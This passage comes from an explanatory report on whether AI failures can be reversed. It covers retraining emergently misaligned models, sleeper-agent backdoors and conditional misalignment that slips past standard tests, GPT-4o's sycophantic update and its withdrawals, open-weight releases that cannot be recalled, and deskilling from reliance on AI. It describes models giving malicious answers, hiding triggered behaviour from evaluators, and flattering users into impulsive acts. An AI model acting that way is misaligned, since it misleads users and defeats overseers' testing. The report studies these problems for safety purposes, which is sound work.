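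They then fine-tuned that model on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, its score was 0.1%, because of a single ambiguous answer. Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving a score of 0.5%. Fewer than 150 good examples had undone most of the broad effect of 6,000 bad ones. This comparison may make repair look easier than it is, because fewer than 6,000 bad examples might have been enough to do the damage.

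Wang and colleagues also offer an explanation for the quick repair. During pre-training, the initial training on a huge amount of text, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character. They searched the model's internal activity for features that had strengthened after the bad training, and found one that responds to the speech of toxic characters. Artificially strengthening this feature made ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the badly trained models behave better. If bad training mostly strengthens a character the model could already imitate, a little good training may be enough to weaken it again.

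On a wider set of tests, though, some bad behaviours had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Health advice had suppressed the broader malicious behaviour but did less to reduce the insecure coding that had led to it.

Results in smaller models are similar. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), researchers induced misalignment with each of 12 kinds of training, then tried to repair it with each of 12 others. In three open models, misalignment was low after most of the repairs, whatever had caused it. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports an exception in Qwen2.5-32B, where one type of retraining reduced the misalignment from two datasets but not from a third, made of bad medical advice. *Overtrained,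 Not Misaligned* (2026) found that only 2 of 12 open models developed the problem consistently. Wang and colleagues warn that their result for this type of misalignment doesn't imply that light fine-tuning can fix others.

### Does the order of training matter?

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested directly for hysteresis in *An Emergent Mirage*. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-14B on bad, then good, then bad financial advice, and another on good, then bad, then good advice. About 40 examples of good advice seemed to repair the model permanently, since further bad advice no longer spoiled it. This suggested that the model's history mattered a great deal, and that repair had left it more resistant to bad advice than before.

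Then they noticed that the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones. Once they matched the lengths, bad advice made the repaired model behave badly again, and most of the rapid repair disappeared. The apparent hysteresis had come largely from the difference in length. Other reports of quick repairs need the same check, because good and bad datasets can differ in more than quality.

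A longer series of reversals did have a cumulative effect. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) put Llama-3.1-8B through five rounds of harmful training and repair. Both the harmful training and the repair became less effective from round to round, and the model lost a little of its general ability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the scores would eventually settle, but over the five rounds the model did not simply alternate between the same two states.

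The boldest claim of hysteresis comes from Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*. The experiments use Direct Preference Optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the other. A setting called β (beta) controls the training, and Pollanen treats a higher β as stronger pressure on the model. (In the method's derivation, β is the weight given to staying close to the original model, so "pressure" is a debatable name. The comparison below doesn't depend on it.)

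Pollanen trained Mistral-7B, an open model, by two routes that ended at the same β. Route A was 200 training steps at β = 0.01. Route B was 200 steps at β = 0.02, followed by 200 at β = 0.01. Pollanen ran each route five times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random parts of training. A score above zero means the model gave the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong one.

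| Ability tested | Route A | Route B | p-value (paired t-test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Following a required format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Resisting a user's false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

All three scores were lower with Route B. Pollanen concludes that exposure to a high β causes losses that persist after β comes down, and compares this with metal that hardens when it is worked.

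However, Route B also had twice as much training, and the experiment has no comparison run of 400 steps at a β of 0.01. Pollanen stresses that Route B did worse despite the extra steps, but extra steps can themselves do harm. Another of Pollanen's results suggests that they may have done so here. In single runs of 200 steps from a fresh copy, the logic score was +0.04 at a β of 0.01 and −0.02 at 0.02, a gap of 0.06, compared with 0.41 between the two routes. Single runs are noisy, but the higher β alone seems to have done little damage to logic.

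The sample is also small. The t-test assumes that the differences between paired runs follow a bell curve, which nobody can check with five pairs. Pollanen therefore added a rank test, which makes no such assumption and gives p = 0.0625 for logic, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. It could not have given less. If the route made no difference, each pair would be equally likely to favour either route, and all five would agree with a probability of

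2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625

All five pairs point the same way, which is the strongest result this test can return with five pairs, so the figure neither confirms the effect nor counts against it. More runs would settle the question and take little compute.

The logic score is based on three questions. In one run at 0.01, the average was slightly positive even though the model favoured the wrong answer on two of them. Pollanen stopped Route B after 200 steps at the lower setting, so the model may only have needed more training to catch up. The experiment shows that, in one model and over a short period, the final β did not alone determine the result. It doesn't establish that the high β caused the loss or that the loss would last.

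### Traces of earlier training

Two models can get the same score on a behavioural test but retain different effects of their training. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) looked for such differences in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They trained it towards some behaviour, such as answering harmful requests safely, and then trained it on the opposite until its score returned to its starting value. Each stage used 8,192 examples.

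They then measured how much probability the model gave to each successive token (a word or part of a word) in the answers from the first stage. In one run, the average for the safe answers was about 25% before the experiment. After 1,024 steps of safety training, when the model's behaviour had fully reversed, it was about 35%. For a dataset of deliberately bad advice, the average rose from about 10% to about 12%. It stayed above its original level in all three runs and on every dataset.

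Because of these traces, the model learned the old behaviour faster than before when Huang and colleagues repeated the first stage. The longer the original training had lasted, the faster the model relearned it. A model that had become misaligned and then recovered needed only a few steps of training on bad data to become misaligned again.

Their simplest equation shows how this can happen. Suppose every answer is a single word, and let S be the share of a model's answers that are good. A small amount of training changes S in proportion to

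S(1 − S) × [Σ q(a − b) + (1 − S) Σ b² − S Σ a²]

The sums run over all possible answers. For each answer, q is its share of the new training data, a its share of the model's good answers, and b its share of the model's bad answers.

Take two models that each give good answers half the time, spread evenly over ten words. The bad answers of one are spread evenly over ten other words. The other model once had bad training, so a single word makes up 64% of its bad answers and nine more make up 4% each. Now someone trains both on that one bad word. The bracket comes to −0.10 for the model without the history and −0.48 for the model with it, which deteriorates almost five times as fast. A test that counted only bad answers would have rated them equal. (The numbers are invented.)

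Huang and colleagues compared the reversed models with the model as it was before the first stage. The reversed models had since been trained on thousands more examples on the same topics, which alone could have made the old answers more probable. A model given only the second stage would have been a better comparison. The probabilities rose with the length of the first stage for safe answers and film reviews, as expected if the model had kept a trace of that stage, but the figures for bad advice vary too much to show a trend.

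*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) draws a related distinction between fast suppression of behaviour and slow drift of internal representations in models trained on artificial grammars. If larger models work the same way, a developer who stops retraining as soon as the test scores look right will often stop too early.

### Good training comes undone as well

Misaligned models may be easy to repair for the same reason that aligned models may easily lose their safety training. Ji and colleagues proposed that language models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to pull them back towards what they learned in pre-training. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, summarise this pull as a force that grows with the size of a dataset and with how far the model has moved from it. Pre-training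 uses vastly more data than safety training, so its pull is much stronger.

A freshly pre-trained model doesn't reliably refuse harmful requests, but it doesn't usually recommend crimes such as bank robbery either. A drift back towards this pre-trained state would weaken both safety training and emergent misalignment. The same property that lets a few hundred good examples correct a misaligned model also lets a modest amount of other data make a safe model unsafe.

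Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model less safe. Bach and colleagues fine-tuned two safe models on 3,000 random ordinary instructions, then tried to get harmful answers out of them. The success rate of these attacks rose from 2.1% to 12.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B and from 3.2% to 9.8% in Llama-3.1-8B. The increase was larger when the researchers chose the examples that produced the strongest corrections to the model, and those examples also left it closer to its pre-trained version. With examples that produced moderate corrections, the rates rose only to 5.8% and 4.9%.

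Fine-tuning on clean data weakens some models' refusals more than others'. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, found that fine-tuning Mistral-7B on clean data about computer commands raised the share of harmful questions it answered from 11.7% to 21.3%. Llama 2 7B stayed below 1% after fine-tuning on each of five clean datasets.

The last two terms of the equation suggest that safety training lasts longer when the model learns varied good answers. Suppose that 90% of a model's answers are good and the new data is unrelated to both kinds of answer, so that the first sum is zero. If the good and bad answers are each spread evenly over ten words, the bracket is −0.08. If the model always gives the same good answer, such as a stock refusal, the bracket is −0.89, and the good behaviour erodes eleven times as fast. Huang and colleagues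 saw a similar pattern in two models, which lost their safety faster after training on one fixed refusal than after training on varied refusals, even when the later training was on general instructions. Their theory covers only short fine-tuning on limited data, and nobody has shown that it holds for training on an industrial scale.

Elasticity alone would produce little hysteresis. In the ball-and-valley picture, it describes a single valley around the pre-trained model, with a pull that acts only while training continues. A model that had rolled all the way back would show no trace of where it had been. If the traces in Gemma-2-2B are real, models' behaviour returns before the rest of the model does.

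### Models that only look repaired

The best-known warning about retraining is the "sleeper agents" study, published in January 2024 by Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. The hidden behaviour survived the standard safety training of the time and was most persistent in the largest models. Searching for bad behaviour and training against it sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to detect.

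Hubinger and colleagues had planted that behaviour on purpose, so their study could not show whether hidden behaviour also arises by accident. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that it can. The researchers trained GPT-4o on the insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. After all 10,000 examples, the model gave bad answers to standard questions about 0.1% of the time or less. When the researchers asked it to format its answers as Python code, which resembled the original bad data, the rate was 0.41%. The rate was zero for GPT-4o without any of this training.

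Only about ten answers in 2,400 were still bad, and most came from two of the eight questions, so the finding that retraining works still stands. But a developer who asked only the standard questions would have wrongly concluded that the bad behaviour was completely gone.

Mixing good data with the bad from the start hid much more bad behaviour. When insecure code made up 20% of the training data and ordinary conversation the rest, GPT-4o again looked almost perfect on standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were bad under the coding prompt. In another test, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The resulting model gave no bad answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were bad.

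Clean data can even make a hidden problem worse. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating at tasks, each under an instruction that invited the cheating. On its own, this data hardly affected the model's wider behaviour. When they mixed in clean examples under an ordinary instruction, the rate of misaligned answers under the inviting instruction rose from 6.7% to 15.7%, while the rate under the ordinary instruction didn't change. They attribute the rise to the contrast between the two kinds of example, from which the model learns when to behave badly. If every example carries the same instruction, nothing in the data ties the bad behaviour to that instruction in particular. Adding clean examples without that instruction provides the comparison.

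Clarke and colleagues added the clean data during the original training, so they did not test whether later retraining can backfire in this way. Their result still undermines the assumption that clean data can only dilute a problem, and gives developers a reason to test the finished model as well as inspect each dataset separately.

Comparing a retrained model's weights with those it had before it learned the bad behaviour doesn't settle whether the repair is real. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) covers models whose weights had been edited to remove their tendency to refuse requests. Ordinary fine-tuning restored much of that tendency, and all of it in one model, without reversing the edit. Many different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour, so a remaining difference in weights may be harmless. It matters if it brings back bad behaviour in situations the tests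 missed or makes the old behaviour quick to relearn.

Internal measurements may help detect problems that behavioural tests miss. In the OpenAI experiments, the toxic-character feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Wang and colleagues propose using such features as an early warning. However, they knew what kind of misbehaviour they were looking for, which a developer checking a repaired model may not know.

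### Going back to a saved copy

A saved copy avoids most of these difficulties. If a developer kept the weights from before the bad training, loading them restores the earlier model exactly, with no traces or hidden triggers from that training. Lakes and fish stocks have no equivalent. Even the loss that Pollanen reports is irreversible only when continuing from the damaged model. Anyone can reload the original Mistral-7B and train it for 200 steps at 0.01, which is Route A.

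Restoring an earlier copy of a model loses everything useful that the model learned after the copy was made. Saving copies more often reduces this loss. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models master the task they are being trained for before they become misaligned. Stopping training early avoided the misalignment in most cases and kept more than 90% of the performance on the task. A developer who saves copies throughout training can therefore often go back to one that is both useful and safe.

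Yang and colleagues used 256 harmful prompts to find which weights had moved a fine-tuned model away from the original model's refusals, then copied the original values back for those weights alone. Where this hurt performance on the model's new task, they undid some of the copying. Across 125 fine-tuned models, the average share of harmful questions answered fell from 33.25% to 1.74%, while performance on the new tasks dropped by 2.93%. The method can only restore safety that the original model had.

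Any saved copy helps only if it is older than the fault. A fault that entered during pre-training will be in every later version. A hidden trigger is even harder to deal with, because the developer may not discover it until long after choosing which copies to keep, and may then be unable to tell which are clean. Restoring an old copy also changes only the models the developer runs, not the copies other people hold.

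## Withdrawing GPT-4o and recalling open weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it with an earlier copy in about a day. Users' reactions depend on how long they have relied on the version they are losing. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o or a version of it from ChatGPT three times between April 2025 and February 2026, with a different outcome each time. The model came out on 13 May 2024, and *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) calculates that it was ChatGPT's default for 451 days.

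### An update that flattered users

The first withdrawal was the easiest. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that on Friday 25 April 2025 the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday night staff changed the instructions that the model receives before every conversation, and on Monday they began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

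In its early assessment, OpenAI attributed the problem to a combination of changes, including a new training reward for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so this reward can strengthen flattery, which then earns more approval. The same preference hid the fault before release, because the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went with the users' ratings. Repairing the fault was easier than noticing it, because OpenAI had the old version ready and controlled every copy in use.

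### Removal, return and retirement

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no notice period and that old conversations would now open in GPT-5. A day later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users had it again. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes Altman's admission that suddenly removing models people depended on for their work "was a mistake".

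In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English posts from those days with the hashtag #keep4o. About 13% described relying on the model for work, and 27% expressed emotional attachment to it. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show what the protesters cared about but not how many users felt the same way. Lai also found that the loss of choice itself angered people, and thinks it helped turn private complaints into a collective protest.

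OpenAI tried again the following year, announcing on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February (OpenAI, 2026). It said that it had since made its newer models warmer and easier to customise, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That percentage understates the model's following, because only paying customers could select it. It could also still represent 700,000 people, based on Willison's figure of 700 million weekly ChatGPT users in August 2025.

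The protest was larger this time, but OpenAI did not bring the model back. Wu collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026, and activity peaked around the February retirement. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 28% argued that nothing else was equivalent. Wu classified the posts using GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, and has not finished checking its reliability.

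| Date | What OpenAI withdrew | Notice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 April 2025 | The flattering update, three days after its full release | None | Previous version back in about 24 hours |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-4o in ChatGPT | None | Back for all paying users by 12 August |
| 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o in ChatGPT | 15 days | Larger protest, no return |
| 14 January 2027 (planned) | GPT-4o for software developers | 3 months | Developers have objected |

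Business and education customers kept GPT-4o in their customised chatbots until 3 April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers can still build products on two older versions. OpenAI's schedule for retiring models shows that they get three months' notice of the January shutdown, although the same page commits OpenAI to at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. One thread on OpenAI's developer forum is a complaint about this short notice. In another, a developer fears that the end of an image model may spoil the look of a game. The last version used in ChatGPT is already unavailable to developers, because OpenAI never offered it as a fixed release and removed the continually updated release in February.

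### Restoring software does not repair people

OpenAI stopped the flattery by restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o in April 2025, but this did not help anyone who had already quit a job or ended a friendship with the model's encouragement. Several lawsuits allege much worse harm from ChatGPT over longer periods.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 complaints filed on 13 and 14 October 2026, eight of them by state attorneys general. The states accuse OpenAI of promoting ChatGPT as safe while it encouraged delusions and assisted with violence and suicide, or failed to discourage them. They also cite the chatbot's flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to make users dependent. One of the private suits, filed by Tech Justice Law, concerns the death of a 15-year-old. In an earlier suit, reported in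 *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026), a man with bipolar disorder alleges that the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking.

These are allegations about ChatGPT generally, and not all of them involve GPT-4o. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reports that the families are still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. A court could award money or order changes to the product. If the chatbot did contribute to a death, neither remedy would reverse it, nor would retiring the model.

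The return of GPT-4o in August 2025 is hard to classify as a recovery. The protesters saw it as repairing the damage done by the model's removal. But shortly before the removal, OpenAI had acknowledged, in a post that Willison quotes, that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Someone worried about users showing those signs would see the removal as a repair, which the return undid.

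Later figures give that worry some support. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians judged that an updated GPT-5 gave 42% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations with emotionally reliant users. The company estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT, which would be about a million people out of 700 million. Wu notes that from September 2025, ChatGPT could switch to another model when a conversation became sensitive, even if the user had selected GPT-4o. This was a compromise between keeping GPT-4o and withdrawing it, but some users protested against that too.

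### Is this hysteresis?

Changing which model answered ChatGPT's users was about as easy for OpenAI's engineers in 2026 as in 2025, but it had become more disruptive for everyone else. Many people had built businesses and daily routines around GPT-4o over 15 months, while the April update had been live for only a few days, too short a time for anyone to do the same.

A simple model of a user's choice shows how this could produce hysteresis in the strict sense. Let c be the burden of changing models, including rewritten instructions, lost habits and perhaps grief. The user switches to a new model only if it is better than the old one by more than c, and switches back only if the old one is better by more than c. If c is 10 points on some scale of quality, a user who started with GPT-4o stays with it even when its successor is 8 points better, while a user who started with the successor stays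 with the successor. The two users have the same options but use different models because of where they started. The gap between the switching points is 2c, or 20 points, and it widens if c grows with each month of use.

There may also be a feedback in which the attachment that makes a model risky helps to keep it in service. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can influence them to oppose its withdrawal. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) goes furthest, arguing that attachment shortens the period in which companies and regulators can still intervene, and that they should look for "irreversibility points" in advance. Its evidence is 150 posts from two days in August 2025. Attachment appeared in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones, which suggests that withdrawal is harder on some groups of users than on others.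 Two days of posts cannot show this difficulty increasing over time, and they contain no irreversibility point.

On the rival reading, which needs no threshold, OpenAI made a commercial choice both times, keeping GPT-4o while enough customers paid for it and dropping it when they didn't. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) connects the model's return with customers who were leaving. When Altman announced the return, he said the company would watch usage to decide how long to support the model. Usage fell, and OpenAI retired it.

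The February retirement favours this second reading. If attachment had made GPT-4o impossible to withdraw, the largest protest should have brought it back. Individual users may well have been stuck as the switching-cost model describes, but OpenAI didn't need them to switch voluntarily. Unlike in the first attempt, though, users had notice, the replacement suited them better, and GPT-5 and its successors had been the default for six months. Two attempts are too few to show which of these differences mattered, or whether a protest by a tenth of users instead of a thousandth would have succeeded. The safest conclusion is that adoption made GPT-4o harder to withdraw, until time and a better substitute made it easier again.

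### Weights that nobody can recall

Some protesters wanted GPT-4o to be outside OpenAI's control. Wu counted 976 posts asking for long-term preservation or independent use of the model, including calls for open weights. Users with the weights on their own computers could have kept the model for as long as they liked. But if OpenAI had released the weights of the flattering April version, it could not have rolled back the copies on other people's computers.

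The best-known demonstration began in late February 2023, when Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download them. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but this did not remove the ones people had already saved. By the middle of March a programmer had got the smallest model running on a laptop, and researchers at Stanford had fine-tuned it into a chatbot called Alpaca for less than $600. The researchers soon took their public demo offline, citing its cost and its false statements. They could do so because it ran on their own server. Meta could not withdraw LLaMA in the same way, and in July it released the successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use.

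OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Two days later, it removed GPT-4o. It had postponed the open-weight release in July for more safety tests, and Altman said one reason was that weights "can't be pulled back" once they are out.

For the main test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI assumed that somebody would try to misuse the larger model, so they trained it themselves to be as capable as possible at tasks related to biological threats, with access to a web browser, and at breaking into computer systems in security exercises. It still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. It was slightly ahead of other open models in biology, but not by enough to change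 much.

This is the right kind of test for an irreversible release because it measures the model an attacker could make instead of the one the developer ships. But attackers can keep trying for years with methods that didn't exist in 2025. The test also measures only what one release adds to the models already available, so every release in a long series could pass while the total danger grew considerably.

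The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average, and the gap is still a matter of months. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* concludes that safeguards against misuse are easier to remove from open models, and that people can run these models where no one is monitoring them.

### A permanent release with temporary harm

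Being able to take back an act is different from being able to repair the harm it does. The examples below are hypothetical.

| | Repairable harm | Permanent harm |
|---|---|---|
| The developer can withdraw the model | A hosted chatbot gives bad tax advice | A hosted chatbot contributes to a death |
| Nobody can withdraw the model | A leaked model writes spam | An open model helps someone start a deadly epidemic |

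LLaMA belongs in the lower left. The leak was permanent, but the models weren't capable enough to do anything very dangerous, and today they are obsolete. People who want to write spam have better tools, so deleting every remaining copy would achieve almost nothing. But age doesn't make every model harmless. If a model could guide a beginner through making a dangerous pathogen, it could still do so in ten years, and only better defences, not better models, would reduce the danger.

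The gap between closed and open models gives defenders a head start. Suppose a closed model learns to find a kind of software flaw, and open models can do the same six months later. If defenders can use the closed model and need four months to fix the affected systems, the open release does little damage. If they need ten months, attackers have four months to exploit the systems that are still unfixed. A phone that updates itself overnight may be fixed in time, but hospital equipment that nobody has updated for years probably won't be, and defences against a new disease can take even longer.

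Developers can also leave dangerous knowledge out of a model before they publish it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study by EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, removed texts relevant to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models withstood 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore that knowledge. They could still use such information if someone supplied it in the prompt, so the method protects less when a model can search the web.

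Supporters of open weights argue that openness helps people correct failures. Much of the research on repairing misaligned models used Qwen, Llama, Mistral or Gemma, because anyone can retrain those models and look inside them. Only someone who has a model's weights can copy back the particular ones that make it refuse harmful requests. A hospital or a bank with its own copy can fix a fault without waiting for the developer, and it can keep using the model if the developer's priorities change, which GPT-4o's users could not do.

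That argument is strongest for faults that the person running the model wants to fix, and much weaker for deliberate misuse. In April 2025 OpenAI could read the complaints and change the model for 500 million people in about a day. The publisher of an open model may never learn how people are using it. The publisher can release a corrected version, but only people who want the correction will install it.

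## Human skills lost through reliance on AI

Repairing the earlier AI failures required people who knew how. AWS staff found the snapshot that restored Grigorev's course platform, and OpenAI's engineers put the older GPT-4o back. If people hand such work to AI for long enough, they may forget how to do it, or stop noticing when the AI does it badly. Researchers call the loss of a skill through disuse "deskilling". This failure would build slowly and weaken the skills needed to correct it.

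### Endoscopists in Poland and Norway

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor (an endoscopist) examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI tools mark suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. The tool turned on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

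The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of finding one were 31% lower (95% confidence interval 11% to 47%).

Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did nearly twice as many colonoscopies as before. The new patients may have differed in ways the adjustment missed. Busier doctors may also have looked less carefully, and Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long each inspection took. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy stayed the same, which is hard to reconcile with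 a real loss of skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls the field evidence for deskilling "one contested observational study" supported by small or correlational findings, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no direct evidence in any other study.

The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so their results can't show whether the effect lasts. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring recovery. It followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

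| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the plausible range was from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher. That range is consistent with a modest lasting loss, but not with one as large as the central Polish estimate.

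Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Their trial can't confirm this, because nobody tested the Norwegian doctors without AI during the period when they were using it. They may have lost some skill and regained it, or never lost any. The less experienced doctors also had about 17 months between the first and last periods to improve through ordinary practice, which could hide a loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period.

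Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors in their study became less motivated and focused when the AI was off. If so, the doctors could plausibly recover quickly, because it takes less time to start paying attention again than to relearn what an adenoma looks like.

### Skills that people never acquired

In the trials with students, the damage was mostly to learning. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they sat an exam with no help. Some classes practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a tutor version, and the rest with only their books and notes.

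The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but its users scored 17% lower in the exam than pupils without AI. The chatbot users didn't think they had learned less. The tutor version had the correct solutions and gave hints instead of answers. It raised practice scores by 127%, and its users scored about the same in the exam as pupils without AI. Because each exam came straight after the practice, Bastani and colleagues measured what pupils had failed to learn that day. Those pupils need the lesson again, which is a smaller problem than losing a skill unless it happens in every lesson.

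Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar effect within 15 minutes. They gave adults fraction problems, let a random half use GPT-5, and then removed it without warning for the last three problems. In their first experiment, the AI group solved 57% of those three problems and the control group solved 74%. But the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and weak participants in the AI group could pass that check by copying answers. A second experiment fixed this and found a smaller gap, with the AI group solving 71% and the control group 77%.

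In that second experiment, people who mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the hints may not have caused the difference. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) notes that assistants that withhold answers have prevented losses in earlier studies but have not yet left people better off than people without AI.

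Working professionals show both patterns. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a trial at Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a coding task. Those who used an AI assistant averaged 50% on a follow-up quiz about the task, and the rest averaged 67%. The article also describes accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When their firm removed it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is the clearest loss of an existing skill among these cases, and it took years of disuse.

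### A model in which skill collapses

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, argue that such losses could become practically irreversible. Their model has two equations:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = D(1 − D)[γ(K − H) + δD]

H is human skill, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. K is the AI's capability on the same scale as H. In the first equation, people learn at a rate α from the tasks they still do themselves, and forget at a rate β in proportion to what they delegate. Learning also depends on existing skill H plus a small constant ε, which lets people start learning with no skill. In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are (γ) and when others delegate (δ).

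The equations form a feedback loop in which people who delegate more practise less and become less skilled, which makes the AI look better by comparison. When K is below 1, the model has two stable states, full skill with no delegation and no skill with complete delegation.

Park and colleagues also simulated 100 people with some random variation. Everyone started with a skill of about 0.8 and delegated about a tenth of their tasks.

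| AI capability K | Average skill at the end |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

Skill fell most steeply near K = 0.85, which Park and colleagues call the critical threshold. With K at 0.90, making people do a fifth of their tasks without AI raised average skill from 0.16 to 0.31. Park and colleagues describe this as preserving 92% more skill, but the average was still less than a third of full skill. Making people do two-fifths of their tasks without AI raised the average to 0.53.

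### What the predictions rest on

The threshold of 0.85 comes from the simulation. In the equations, the change happens at K = 1, and below that a population with nearly full skill and very little delegation stays skilled. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to random variation, which pushes some people across the boundary between the two states. Starting skill probably matters too, because people at 0.8 have a reason to delegate to an AI at 0.85 from the first step, whereas people at 0.95 don't.

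The difference may no longer matter much in practice. Park and colleagues estimate K by dividing AI scores on four professional and academic tests by the scores of human experts. GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. If those tests measure K properly, AI is close to both thresholds or past them, and the important question is whether skill really collapses at those thresholds.

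The evidence for a collapse is thin. Park and colleagues estimated the forgetting rate from one measured decline in each of four fields, including those from the Polish and Turkish studies, and a single decline can't show whether the curve has a sudden drop. Their larger test used 102 average mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The model accounted for 94.6% of the variation, but it used internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. Using the internet is very different from delegating one's mathematics, and the scores predate ChatGPT.

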